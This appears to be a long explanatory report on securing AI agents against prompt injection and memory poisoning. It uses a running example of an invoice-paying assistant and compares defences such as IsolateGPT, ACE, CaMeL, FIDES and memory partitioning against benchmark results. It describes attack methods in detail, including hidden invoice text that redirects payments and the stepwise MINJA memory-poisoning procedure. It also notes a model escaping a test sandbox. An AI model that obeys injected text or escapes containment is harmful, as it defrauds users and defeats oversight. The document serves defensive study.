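Of the 103 requests, 62 used one app or none. An invoice assistant needs at least a mailbox, a supplier file and a payment service, so the company should expect requests to take closer to twice as long. The test with several apps was artificial, since it used 26 apps, one for each letter, to type words. The prototype also started every spoke afresh, which a working product could avoid. But the researchers granted permissions automatically, so the times do not include waiting for a person. In a sample of one-tenth of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

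IsolateGPT and the system without isolation scored the same on the three sets of requests that used apps, but in a case study isolation left a flight booking incomplete. A user had told a medical app about recent heart surgery. The system without isolation later passed this information to a flight-booking app that had asked for personal details. In IsolateGPT, the user refused to share the data, which kept the surgery private but also withheld the name and e-mail address needed for the booking. Wu and colleagues consider the extra typing this causes necessary for security. A permission request that let the user share only selected fields would reduce that typing.

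### Attacks through the permitted channel

In one of Wu and colleagues' case studies, IsolateGPT stops a malicious ride-hailing app from adding $10 to a rival's fare. Li and colleagues got a similar attack to work. Their malicious app returned instructions instead of a fare, and its spoke repeated them word for word. The hub then added this output to the context of a model that decided what to do next, and the model reported an inflated fare for the rival. In a variation, the malicious output made the system stop with an error before it asked the rival app for a fare.

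The processes stayed separate throughout both attacks. The harmful text reached the hub in the app's answer, which the hub had to receive for the app to be useful. Li and colleagues' third attack, through QuickRide's description, exploited Wu and colleagues' assumption that somebody vets descriptions before apps enter the store. Yet Wu and colleagues also allow for attackers who persuade users to install apps from elsewhere. Li and colleagues illustrate each attack with one case, which shows that the defence has a gap but not how often an attack would succeed.

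Their alternative, ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), makes the plan before any app can influence it. A model reads only the user's request and writes a short program using imaginary apps, such as "load document" and "summarise text". A second stage matches each imaginary app with installed ones, judging each pair separately so that one app's description cannot rule out another app. It prefers apps that need fewer privileges and checks where data will flow. For example, it would reject a plan that sends bank details to an e-mail app with no clearance for financial data, if the user had labelled the data correctly. Each app then runs in its own container, and no model in ACE's planning system reads the app's output.

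ACE blocked all 1,054 InjecAgent attacks. This follows almost directly from the design, because the model never reads the attack text and so cannot follow it. The test counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's app runs, so it would not detect false data sent to a legitimate app.

With the best combination of models, ACE completed 75.2 per cent of the legitimate tasks. It found the right app in 82.1 per cent of cases, and 91.7 per cent of those then ran correctly. With GPT-4o in both planning roles, it completed 47.2 per cent. Without a figure for an unprotected system on the same tasks, it is hard to say how many of the failures ACE caused. Li and colleagues also do not analyse container escapes, although OpenAI's models have since escaped from a test environment.

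These percentages come from older models. Wu and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and Li and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may plan more reliably, but they may also be better at finding flaws in a sandbox. Jing and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, describe research on controlling execution as less systematic than research on attacks from users and the environment. They call for tests that measure harm, completed tasks and overhead together.

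### A wrong payment from a perfect sandbox

Suppose the accounts-payable company has flawless isolation. Each task runs in a new virtual machine, the allowlist contains only the mail server, the supplier file and the payment service, and a gateway records every request. The invoice with the hidden sentence arrives by e-mail, which is a permitted channel. The assistant follows the hidden sentence and asks the payment service to send $4,800 to the fraudster's account. The gateway forwards the request because it has a permitted destination, the correct format and a valid credential. If the payment service accepts any account number, the company loses the money.

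The sandbox still limited the attack. The same sentence could not have made the assistant copy the supplier list to a stranger's server, install a program or open the payroll files. The fraudster could do only what the payment service and the other two connections allowed.

Separating the apps might not prevent the loss either. If the company put the mailbox and the payment service in different IsolateGPT spokes, the hub would warn the clerk about requests outside its plan. But processing invoices normally means taking details from e-mail and making payments, so this request would probably fit the plan. The clerk would still have to confirm the payment, and could catch the fraud if the confirmation screen showed that the account was new.

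With ACE, the hidden sentence could not add a step to the plan. The plan would still pass the fraudster's account number to the payment service as ordinary data if it copied the number from the invoice, but would pay the account already on record if it looked the number up in the supplier file.

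## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions

The accounts-payable assistant receives the fraudster's sentence as ordinary tool output, through a mailbox that any usable sandbox has to leave open. OWASP lists this kind of attack as Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01). According to *OWASP ASI01 — Agent Goal Hijack*, a guide by the security vendor Adversa AI, the most critical cases are "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

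In January 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. Bhavsar, Branconier and Lacey explain in *OWASP ASI01* that the attacker sent one e-mail with hidden instructions. The recipient never opened it, but Copilot came across it during a routine search, followed the instructions and leaked data. Outgoing mail is another channel that usually has to stay open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits e-mail, an injected prompt can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

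### Hijacking tests since January 2025

AgentDojo is a widely used set of simulated environments for testing these attacks. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases across office work, travel, Slack messaging and banking. In each security test, an agent working on a user's legitimate task comes across text containing an attacker's instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

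NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Staff at NIST and AISI then wrote new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, and the strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time on office tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

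The model was the same in both tests, so the 11 per cent mostly reflected which attacks the testers had tried. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate on five harmful tasks, from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25, and a fraudster can send 25 invoices at almost no cost. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance, practically all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some must have been much harder than others.

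About a year later, NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but not the reverse. A company can therefore reduce its risk by choosing its model carefully, but none of the 13 was safe enough to be the only protection for a payment.

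Special training and filters have not solved the problem either. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues broke a combination of two such defences with a 100 per cent success rate, and 12 others about as easily.

### Six ways to build a narrower agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that models will continue to obey some injected instructions. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which more limited agents can. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe, because a reply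 could leak private data through a link or influence what the agent does later.

They describe six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees:

| Pattern | How it works | What malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, though a user's own text can influence the choice |
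| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the details of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Put false values into the second model's answers |
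| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which can call tools and models without tools | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request from the context before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that looks for this month's invoices and e-mails them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and sends the mail, an instruction in a file could make it send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have achieved the same result by supplying a real invoice.

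Planning first gives less protection to an assistant that makes payments. As with ACE, the hidden sentence couldn't add a step to the plan, but it could still change the account number in a planned payment.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. A second model reads the text, and its answer goes into a named variable, such as ACCOUNT. The planner can write "pay the amount to ACCOUNT" but can't see the variable's contents, and ordinary software fills in the value when it makes the call. This keeps any instructions in the value from reaching the planner, but the value can still be false. IsolateGPT, by contrast, lets free text pass between apps if the user consents.

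### The invoice in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, deals with false values by recording where each value came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts: a privileged model that plans, a quarantined model that reads untrusted data, and an interpreter that runs the plan. If Ana asked it to pay today's invoices, it would work like this:

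1. The privileged model receives Ana's request and the list of tools, but no e-mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs details from an e-mail, the quarantined model extracts them. According to TechSpot, this model has no tools or memory.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its origin. A value computed from several others inherits the origins of all of them.
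5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the user.

A simplified program for Ana's request might be:

```
for mail in read_mailbox("today"):
    bill = quarantined("find order number, amount, account", mail)
    order = look_up_order(bill.order_number)
    pay(order.supplier, bill.amount, bill.account)
```

Invoice 418 contains the hidden sentence. The quarantined model may follow it and return the fraudster's account, ending 0417, instead of the supplier's. The interpreter stores the number with the tag "invoice 418, from outside the company". When the program reaches the payment, the interpreter checks the tag against the company's policy, which accepts only account numbers from the supplier file or from Ana. This number came from an invoice, so the interpreter stops the payment. It could refuse outright,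 or show Ana the new number beside the one on file and let her decide.

The interpreter did not have to recognise the hidden sentence as an attack. It would also block an honest supplier's new account number, and a clerk would then have to confirm it. The protection depends on the policy as well as the tags. If the policy required only that each payment match an unpaid invoice, CaMeL would send the money to the fraudster.

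An injected request for a copy of the supplier list would fail earlier, because the program has no line that sends the list anywhere. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes from a formal analysis of dual-model agents that an injection cannot add calls to the plan.

The company could avoid the blocked payment by having the program take the account from the supplier file. But the program finds the supplier using an order number from the invoice, so the invoice still influences which account is paid. A policy that refused every value an outsider had influenced would therefore block honest payments too. A workable policy would let an invoice select a supplier already on file but not supply a new account. A fraudster could then cause a payment to the wrong existing supplier, but not to himself unless he was also on file.

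### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the agent revise its plan as it works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind:

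trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for this combination. For example, a summary of a trusted order and an untrusted invoice is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both documents may read the summary.

Software outside the model checks these labels before each tool call. Under the strict form of the rules, the agent may take a consequential action only if both the decision to act and every detail of the call are trusted. It may send data only to people on the data's list of readers.

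Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, but its planning model may open a variable when it needs the contents to choose its next step. From then on, the planner's whole context is untrusted, and the rules block payments and other consequential actions. The planner can avoid this by asking a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether an e-mail requests a meeting. A policy can let the planner act on a yes or no, because a single bit is too small to contain an instruction. But the answer can still be wrong: if the question is whether the goods have arrived, a false "yes" from a supplier's e-mail could release a payment.

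The strict rule would stop the payment to account 0417 because the number comes from an untrusted invoice. But Costa and colleagues used a looser rule for payments in their experiments. It checked whether the context was trusted when the agent decided to pay, and ignored the labels on the payment details. If the assistant decided to pay on Ana's instruction and took the account number from a hidden variable, the looser rule would allow the payment to the fraudster.

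### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran each agent with and without the label checks. The averages below weight AgentDojo's four environments equally.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Banking tasks completed without an attack | Average of all tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 98.8% | 84.3% |
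| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.5% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 52.5% | 50.0% |

The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues thought AgentDojo had scored incorrectly, such as a call that the rules blocked before it took effect. They also exclude attacks that only changed the text of an answer, such as a false recommendation to a traveller.

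The checks stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted. With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent did, but still far fewer than an unprotected agent. With o1, a model better at reasoning, the average share of tasks completed fell from about 84 per cent for the unprotected basic agent to 61 per cent for FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues also report a loss of only 6.3 percentage points with o1, but that was with the checks off, so a buyer can't have both that small loss and the guarantee against attacks.

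Reports on CaMeL are similarly mixed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss in task performance comparatively modest. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that the overall loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across the six model configurations in CaMeL's main evaluation. A company would have to measure the loss with its own model.

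Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons overlook a benefit of labels, which let an agent act without asking a human unless the action would break a rule. Earlier studies required protected agents to finish without human help, but compared them with unprotected agents that could act without asking anyone. In practice, a careful operator makes an unprotected agent ask before every consequential action.

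Prudentia's designers measured how many AgentDojo tasks agents could complete without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent completed 24.3 per cent, the same agent with labels 35.5 per cent, and FIDES 50.1 per cent. Prudentia reached 59.1 per cent by telling the planning model about the labels and rules so that it could avoid breaking them. With o4-mini and approvals available, FIDES completed 75.7 per cent of tasks and needed about 37 approvals in total, while Prudentia completed 73.2 per cent and needed about 19.

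Labels could therefore save work for a company that already has a clerk approve every payment, but the lost tasks matter more for one that would otherwise let its assistant pay unsupervised. The figures also depend on the assumption that people approve every legitimate request and refuse every malicious one, which is optimistic given what NIST says about consent fatigue.

Prudentia lets a user vouch for a document, which saves some approvals. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, the user can declare the e-mail trusted once instead of approving ten calls. This would be risky for invoices. Ana could look at invoice 418, see nothing wrong because the hidden sentence is white on white, and vouch for it. The planning model would then read that sentence as trusted text. The company would need to show her the extracted text, which includes the sentence, before she decided.

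Kolluri and colleagues also ran Prudentia on WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Across four models, the attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia took about as many steps as the basic agent, but the legitimate tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never had to read the untrusted text to choose its next action. Harder tasks can take longer, because each question to a quarantined model adds a call. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this increases delay and token use in FIDES, which they had not optimised for efficiency.

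### What the designers guarantee

If the operator has labelled the data correctly and written the right policy, and the enforcing software works, untrusted data can't cause a tool call that the policy forbids. This guarantee holds even if the quarantined model follows every injected instruction in its input, and even if the attack is new. A measured success rate like NIST's 11 per cent gives no such guarantee for new attacks.

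CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. An attacker who controls a tool's description can still mislead the planner, as QuickRide did. The guarantee also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. If the planning model misunderstands Ana and writes a program that pays every invoice twice, the tags will be correct and the duplicate payments will still go through.

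FIDES protects secrets only against direct copying. Suppose a program reads Ana's private notes and e-mails an outsider "yes" if the notes mention a merger and "no" if they don't. Neither word is secret, so both messages pass the check, but the outsider learns whether the notes mention a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes such a leak in a dual-model agent with tags. Costa and colleagues chose not to block these leaks because doing so would essentially prevent an agent from writing anything public after reading anything private.

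Correct labels may be the hardest condition to meet. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That was a sensible way to test the mechanism, but it relied on knowing where the attacks would come from, which a real company would not know. A company would probably mark its supplier file as trusted, and if a forgotten test page let outsiders edit the file, the checks would accept a false account number from it.

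The software that enforces the policy can also be hard to verify. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that even a restricted form of Python has features that make a program's data flows hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. Labels can also be lost when an agent stores data for later use. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by keeping labels attached to the data across requests.

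### Tasks that require following a document

Some tasks can't be planned in advance because the right action depends on what the agent reads. Ana might ask the assistant to do whatever a supplier's letter requires, which could be a refund, a new order or nothing. Kolluri and colleagues note that a CaMeL plan can't depend on results that arrive while it runs. FIDES lets the agent read the letter and change its plan, but then blocks a refund unless a person approves it.

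Some kinds of work depend more than others on data the agent has yet to read. Costa and colleagues classified 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks as dependent on such data, compared with about 44 per cent of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES failed these tasks by design, because it can't distinguish an honest file from a malicious one.

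AgentDojo may also understate the problem. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks in which the agent must change its plan and, as *StepGuard* (2026) explains, some third-party instructions are helpful. *AgentDyn* (2026) focuses on whether agents remain useful with defences in place and reports that its attacks are relatively weak against the latest models, so the benchmark is better suited to measuring lost usefulness than security.

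Better models can reduce the loss by asking narrower questions or finding plans that avoid untrusted text, but they can't eliminate the loss entirely. When Ana tells the assistant to do what a letter says, she gives the letter's author some control over its actions, which these designs are meant to prevent. The company could have the assistant read the letter and propose actions for Ana to approve, but those proposals would have the same weakness as any plan an agent makes after reading a stranger's text.

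### False claims and missing rules

An attacker may also succeed without breaking any rule. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses an AgentDojo bill that contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. A list of approved payees stops the extra payment because the attacker's account isn't on it, but it doesn't stop an injection that makes the agent pay an approved biller a second time. Checking the account number's origin wouldn't help either, since the number is genuine. The company still needs the policy engine's separate rule against duplicate payments.

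Such rules take work to write. Costa and colleagues used only three general policies for 27 tools, but their general rule for payments would let a false account number through. Writing a rule about where account numbers may come from requires knowing how the company pays its suppliers, and someone has to update the rule when the procedure changes.

Models could do some of this work. In one version of Progent, a policy language mentioned earlier, a model writes a policy for each request. *NOMOS* reports that Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5 to 5.6 per cent but also lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 16.7 percentage points. It notes that a policy written for a single request is sometimes too narrow for the task. NOMOS instead converts an organisation's written policies into fixed rules and checks them before any agent runs. This takes less computation during a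 task because no model has to write or update rules. But if the company's payment manual doesn't require account numbers to come from the supplier file, the converted rules probably won't either.

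## Isolating memory

CaMeL and FIDES limit what untrusted text can do within one task. But if the accounts-payable assistant copies part of an invoice into its notes, that text can influence another task weeks later, and by then there may be no record that an outsider wrote it.

### Kinds of memory

The software discards a session's context when the session ends. Notes kept across sessions, for example that a supplier always splits its invoices in two, last until somebody deletes them. Some products keep notes in a short list that the user can read and correct. Others use a model to extract facts from each conversation and store them in a database that users normally can't inspect.

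A document store is a collection of documents, such as contracts or old e-mails, that the agent searches while it works. The software typically compares an embedding of the current request with embeddings of the stored passages and adds the closest matches to the context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Some agents store their own past conversations in the same way. An outsider can plant text in such a store with a single document.

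Several users or agents can also share notes or a document store. If Ana and her colleague Ben use the same notes, a malicious invoice that the assistant reads for Ben can affect a payment it makes for Ana.

### Harm long after the attack

Suppose the assistant saves the false account number from invoice 418 in March and uses it in April to pay a genuine invoice. The trace of the April task contains Ana's request, the genuine invoice, the assistant's own note and the payment. An investigator would find no attack in it, because the evidence is in the March trace, which the company may have deleted. By then the fraudster may also have abandoned the e-mail address.

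*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an e-mail containing an instruction to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address, falsely presented as the user's preference. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one that saves the preference might leak every invoice from then on.

Stored text can also escape checks that would have applied when it arrived. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that software often places retrieved notes in the system prompt, the part of the context reserved for the operator. Developers train models to trust that part most, and filters that inspect tool output don't examine it. Ye and colleagues found that models respond more to how text sounds than to its label, so the extra trust may matter less than it seems, but the filters miss these notes regardless of the model.

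### Poisoned notes and leaked notes

OWASP's ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, is an integrity failure, because false or hostile content enters what the agent relies on. Hidden Context Exposure, eighth in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications, is a confidentiality failure. Text that the operator put in the context for the model's use, such as standing instructions or retrieved notes, reaches somebody who should not see it. For example, if the notes record a discount from one supplier, the assistant could mention it in an e-mail to a competitor. This can happen without an attacker, and checking the note for accuracy would not prevent it.

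Singapore's draft register has a risk of each kind, "poisoned memory" and "sensitive data leakage across memory contexts". It lists these controls:

| Control | Applies to | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlists and denylists for the categories of information that may enter memory | Both risks | 0, compulsory |
| Filtering of new entries for known unsafe patterns | Poisoned memory | 1, adopt or adapt |
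| A log of every change to memory, with details of its source | Both risks | 2, recommended for high-risk systems |

An auditor could partly check the compulsory control. If the company's denylist includes bank details, the auditor can send the assistant an invoice with an invented account number and then search its notes for that number. The check is easy when memory consists of fixed fields, such as "preferred contact" and "delivery days", because ordinary software can reject everything else. If the notes are free text, the system has to classify each sentence, and a few test invoices would show little about how reliably it does so.

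Even perfectly enforced lists would leave a gap, because they sort information by subject and not by source. The false instruction to forward invoices looks like a user preference, so an allowlist that admits preferences would admit it. Logging the source could help distinguish Ana's preferences from a stranger's, but the register makes that control optional for most systems.

The memory rows don't mention separate stores, expiry or rollback. Yet Khoo and colleagues rely on separation in their own example, where they rate both of the research agent's memory risks too low to require action, partly because only the system's owner can update its memory and the agent never receives earlier conversations. A company could adopt these low ratings without having the restrictions that justify them.

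### Attacks on shared stores

Early experiments gave the attacker a great deal of access. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could add entries to an agent's memory store and insert a trigger phrase into a user's request. They optimised the phrase so that the embeddings of requests containing it were close together and far from those of ordinary requests. The poisoned entries were then the nearest matches for those requests.

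They tested the attack on agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records. With less than 0.1 per cent of the entries poisoned, the agents retrieved a poisoned entry 82 per cent of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1 per cent. The attack needed only a tiny share of poisoned entries in these tests, but few fraudsters can both write to a company's database and choose the words Ana uses.

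Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account on an agent that stores everyone's requests and its own reasoning in one memory. For a medical agent, it works like this:

1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false explanation that A's data is now saved under patient B.
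2. The agent accepts the explanation, looks up B, and stores the request with its reasoning.
3. The attacker repeats similar requests, removing a little more of the explanation each time. The agent retrieves its earlier records as examples and continues to reason in the same way.
4. Eventually the memory contains ordinary-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B.
5. When another user asks for A's prescription, the agent retrieves these records, imitates them and returns B's.

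Dong and colleagues usually made 15 such requests for each pair of patients, medicines or products, mixed with 50 harmless ones. On average, 98.2 per cent of the attacker's requests produced the intended false reasoning, and the agents later repeated it for 76.8 per cent of the victims' questions. Adding more harmless requests sometimes weakened the attack. On one set of hospital records, the success rate fell from 68.9 per cent with 25 harmless requests to 31.1 per cent with 100, but it stayed above 80 per cent in the other two settings they tested.

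Giving each user a separate memory would stop an attacker who uses only their own account. Dong and colleagues object that the attacker could hijack another user's account, although they don't test this. The objection is true but weak, because the attacker would then have to steal each victim's account, whereas any account is enough when memory is shared. Dong and colleagues also recommend isolating memory alongside strong authentication.

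These experiments used older models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and did not cover the accounts-payable company's main problem, text from outsiders who have no account. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) observed that research on defences had concentrated on attacks like AgentPoison and MINJA.

### One e-mail and a hundred harmless sessions

Das and colleagues tested defences against outsiders. Their attack begins with an e-mail to an assistant that can read and send mail. While reading the inbox, the assistant saves hidden instructions from the e-mail to its memory. The instructions have no visible effect until the user discusses money, health, law, tax or identity documents. The assistant then e-mails the user's message to the attacker. The poisoned memory therefore exposes the user's new messages rather than the notes stored in it.

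The researchers used an automated search to improve the e-mail for each topic, type of memory and defence, then tested it on cases with new wording and personal details. Each success rate below comes from 60 runs. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the type of memory. Against GPT-5-mini, the success rate ranged from 15 per cent with a user-readable list to 85 per cent with automatically extracted facts. Success varied considerably with the order of the harmless sessions and did not decline steadily as they accumulated.

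The attacker in these tests knew the agent's instructions, memory design and tools, so the results are closer to a worst case than to a typical attack. Das and colleagues also tried e-mails optimised for GPT-5-mini on the larger GPT-5. The e-mails succeeded 70 per cent of the time when the agent's memory was a searchable history, and never when it held extracted facts.

They then tried four defences. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with two types of memory. "Tasks" is the average success rate over seven kinds of legitimate work.

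| Defence | Searchable history: attacks | Searchable history: tasks | Extracted facts: attacks | Extracted facts: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 80% | 94% |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | 10% | 76% |
| Save nothing once the agent has read the inbox | 5% | 71% | 5% | 66% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | 20% | 79% |
| Label entries from such sessions, and block sending wherever the inbox or a labelled entry has been read | 0% | 71% | 0% | 65% |

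A rate of 5 per cent is only three runs, so the small differences between the stronger defences mean little. An agent with no memory also had a rate of 5 per cent, perhaps because it sometimes found the malicious e-mail again in the later session. The length limit was much weaker, since an attacker can write a shorter instruction. It did not reduce Gemini's rate of 85 per cent with the user-readable list.

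Das and colleagues prove that the labelling defence always prevents this attack if every label is correct. They don't claim that it works when an agent transfers tainted content into an unlabelled entry. The proof covers only tools that send data out, so an operator would have to add payments to the list of blocked actions.

The averages don't show which tasks fail. Saving only the user's messages prevents the agent from recalling its own advice, such as a plan it proposed last week. Saving nothing after reading the inbox would suit an assistant that rarely opens mail, but the accounts-payable assistant reads mail in almost every session and would have practically no memory. For this company, saving only Ana's messages is probably the better choice. Removing memory would make an assistant less useful for many purposes. Gemini without memory averaged 18 per cent on these tasks, though Das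 and colleagues chose most of them to test memory.

### From storage to harm

*MemoryDojo*, from November 2026, follows a malicious instruction through five open-source memory systems. Yang and colleagues joined AgentDojo tasks into long series of sessions and added the instruction to one tool result near the start. Later sessions began with a fresh context, so the instruction could affect them only through memory. In the most demanding test, the memory already contained about 48 sessions of harmless conversation. GPT-5.6-Luna produced these results:

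| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | Runs that carried it out at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Storing a malicious instruction in memory doesn't always lead to harm. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had saved the instruction word for word, but its search returned only short facts that didn't include it. A company that judged security by counting poisoned entries would have ranked Graphiti as the least secure of the five systems.

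These rates are far below those in *Trojan Hippo*, but the two studies measured different things. *Trojan Hippo* counted only sessions in which the user raised the attacker's chosen topic, while *MemoryDojo* counted every later task. The harmless history also came before the attack in *MemoryDojo* and after it in *Trojan Hippo*. Letta's rate was not zero in every test. When its memory started empty and the attack text was optimised for Letta, the same model carried out the instruction in 46 per cent of later tasks.

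Yang and colleagues also found that poison spreads within memory. An agent retrieves a poisoned instruction, acts on it, and saves a record that repeats the instruction. With optimised attacks on A-MEM, agents retrieved at least one such copy in about 63 per cent of the later tasks in which they retrieved poison. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

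### The effect of separate stores

Partitioning memory limits how many sessions can retrieve a poisoned note. If each session has a probability p of retrieving it, the chance that at least one of n sessions does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p, the chance that a session retrieves the note, is 5 per cent. If 50 sessions share one store, the chance that at least one retrieves it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If the company splits the store so that only five sessions can reach the note, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If only a quarter of retrievals lead to a harmful action, the chance of at least one such action is about 47 per cent with the shared store and 6 per cent with the smaller one.

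The formula assumes that retrieval in each session is independent, but similar requests tend to retrieve the same notes. The Memora runs in the table averaged about 21 later tasks. With an independent 5.3 per cent chance per task, about 68 per cent of runs would have carried out the instruction at least once, but only 45 per cent did. Some of the difference arises because the runs varied in length. The rest suggests that harm was concentrated in certain runs, in which case the formula overstates how many runs are affected and understates the harm in each affected run.

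Splitting a store at random would also protect the company less than these figures suggest. A fraudster could send ten invoices and poison all ten stores, returning the chance of at least one retrieval to 92 per cent. A smaller store contains fewer harmless notes to compete with the poisoned one. For A-MEM and Memora, adding the harmless history cut retrieval by more than 30 percentage points, so removing notes could raise it. If p rose to 20 per cent in the smaller store, the chance over five sessions would be 67 per cent.

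The company should therefore divide memory according to who can influence it. If the assistant keeps separate notes for each supplier, a fraudster posing as one supplier can't affect payments to the others, and the assistant can't reveal one supplier's discount to another. The surrounding software has to choose which supplier's notes the assistant uses, based on the company's own records.

Separate stores for each user would protect Ana from text that entered through Ben's work, but the assistant would have to learn everything twice. The company could add a common store that every session can read and only authorised staff can change. If memory were separated by supplier, the assistant might miss that two suppliers have given the same bank account, which is a common sign of fraud, so ordinary software would have to check the supplier file for this. Jing and colleagues think partitioned memory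 may prove more durable than filtering prompts, but their survey doesn't measure the difference.

### Source labels and summaries

Each memory entry should have a source label that identifies the document or person it came from, the session in which the agent saved it, and any earlier entries it draws on. In April, the label on the assistant's note about account 0417 would then still point to invoice 418, and fixed code could prevent the note from being used for a payment.

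Summaries tend to destroy this information, and agents condense long notes much as Codex condenses a long history. Suppose the assistant combines Ana's remark that a supplier prefers e-mail with the false account number from the invoice:

"Prefers contact by e-mail; account ends in 0417."

If the software labels this sentence as the assistant's own, it loses the record that the false number came from the fraudster. If it labels the whole sentence as untrusted, Ana's remark becomes untrusted too. After enough rounds of summarising, nearly every note will have some outside text among its sources and be labelled untrusted, so the label will no longer help tell notes apart.

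The company can reduce the problem by summarising trusted and untrusted notes separately, keeping the original notes and linking each summary to them. This takes more storage and keeps personal data for longer. The company can also keep some facts out of the notes entirely. For example, the assistant can look up bank details in the supplier file every time, so storing an account number in the notes saves almost nothing and creates an opportunity for fraud.

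### Review, expiry and rollback

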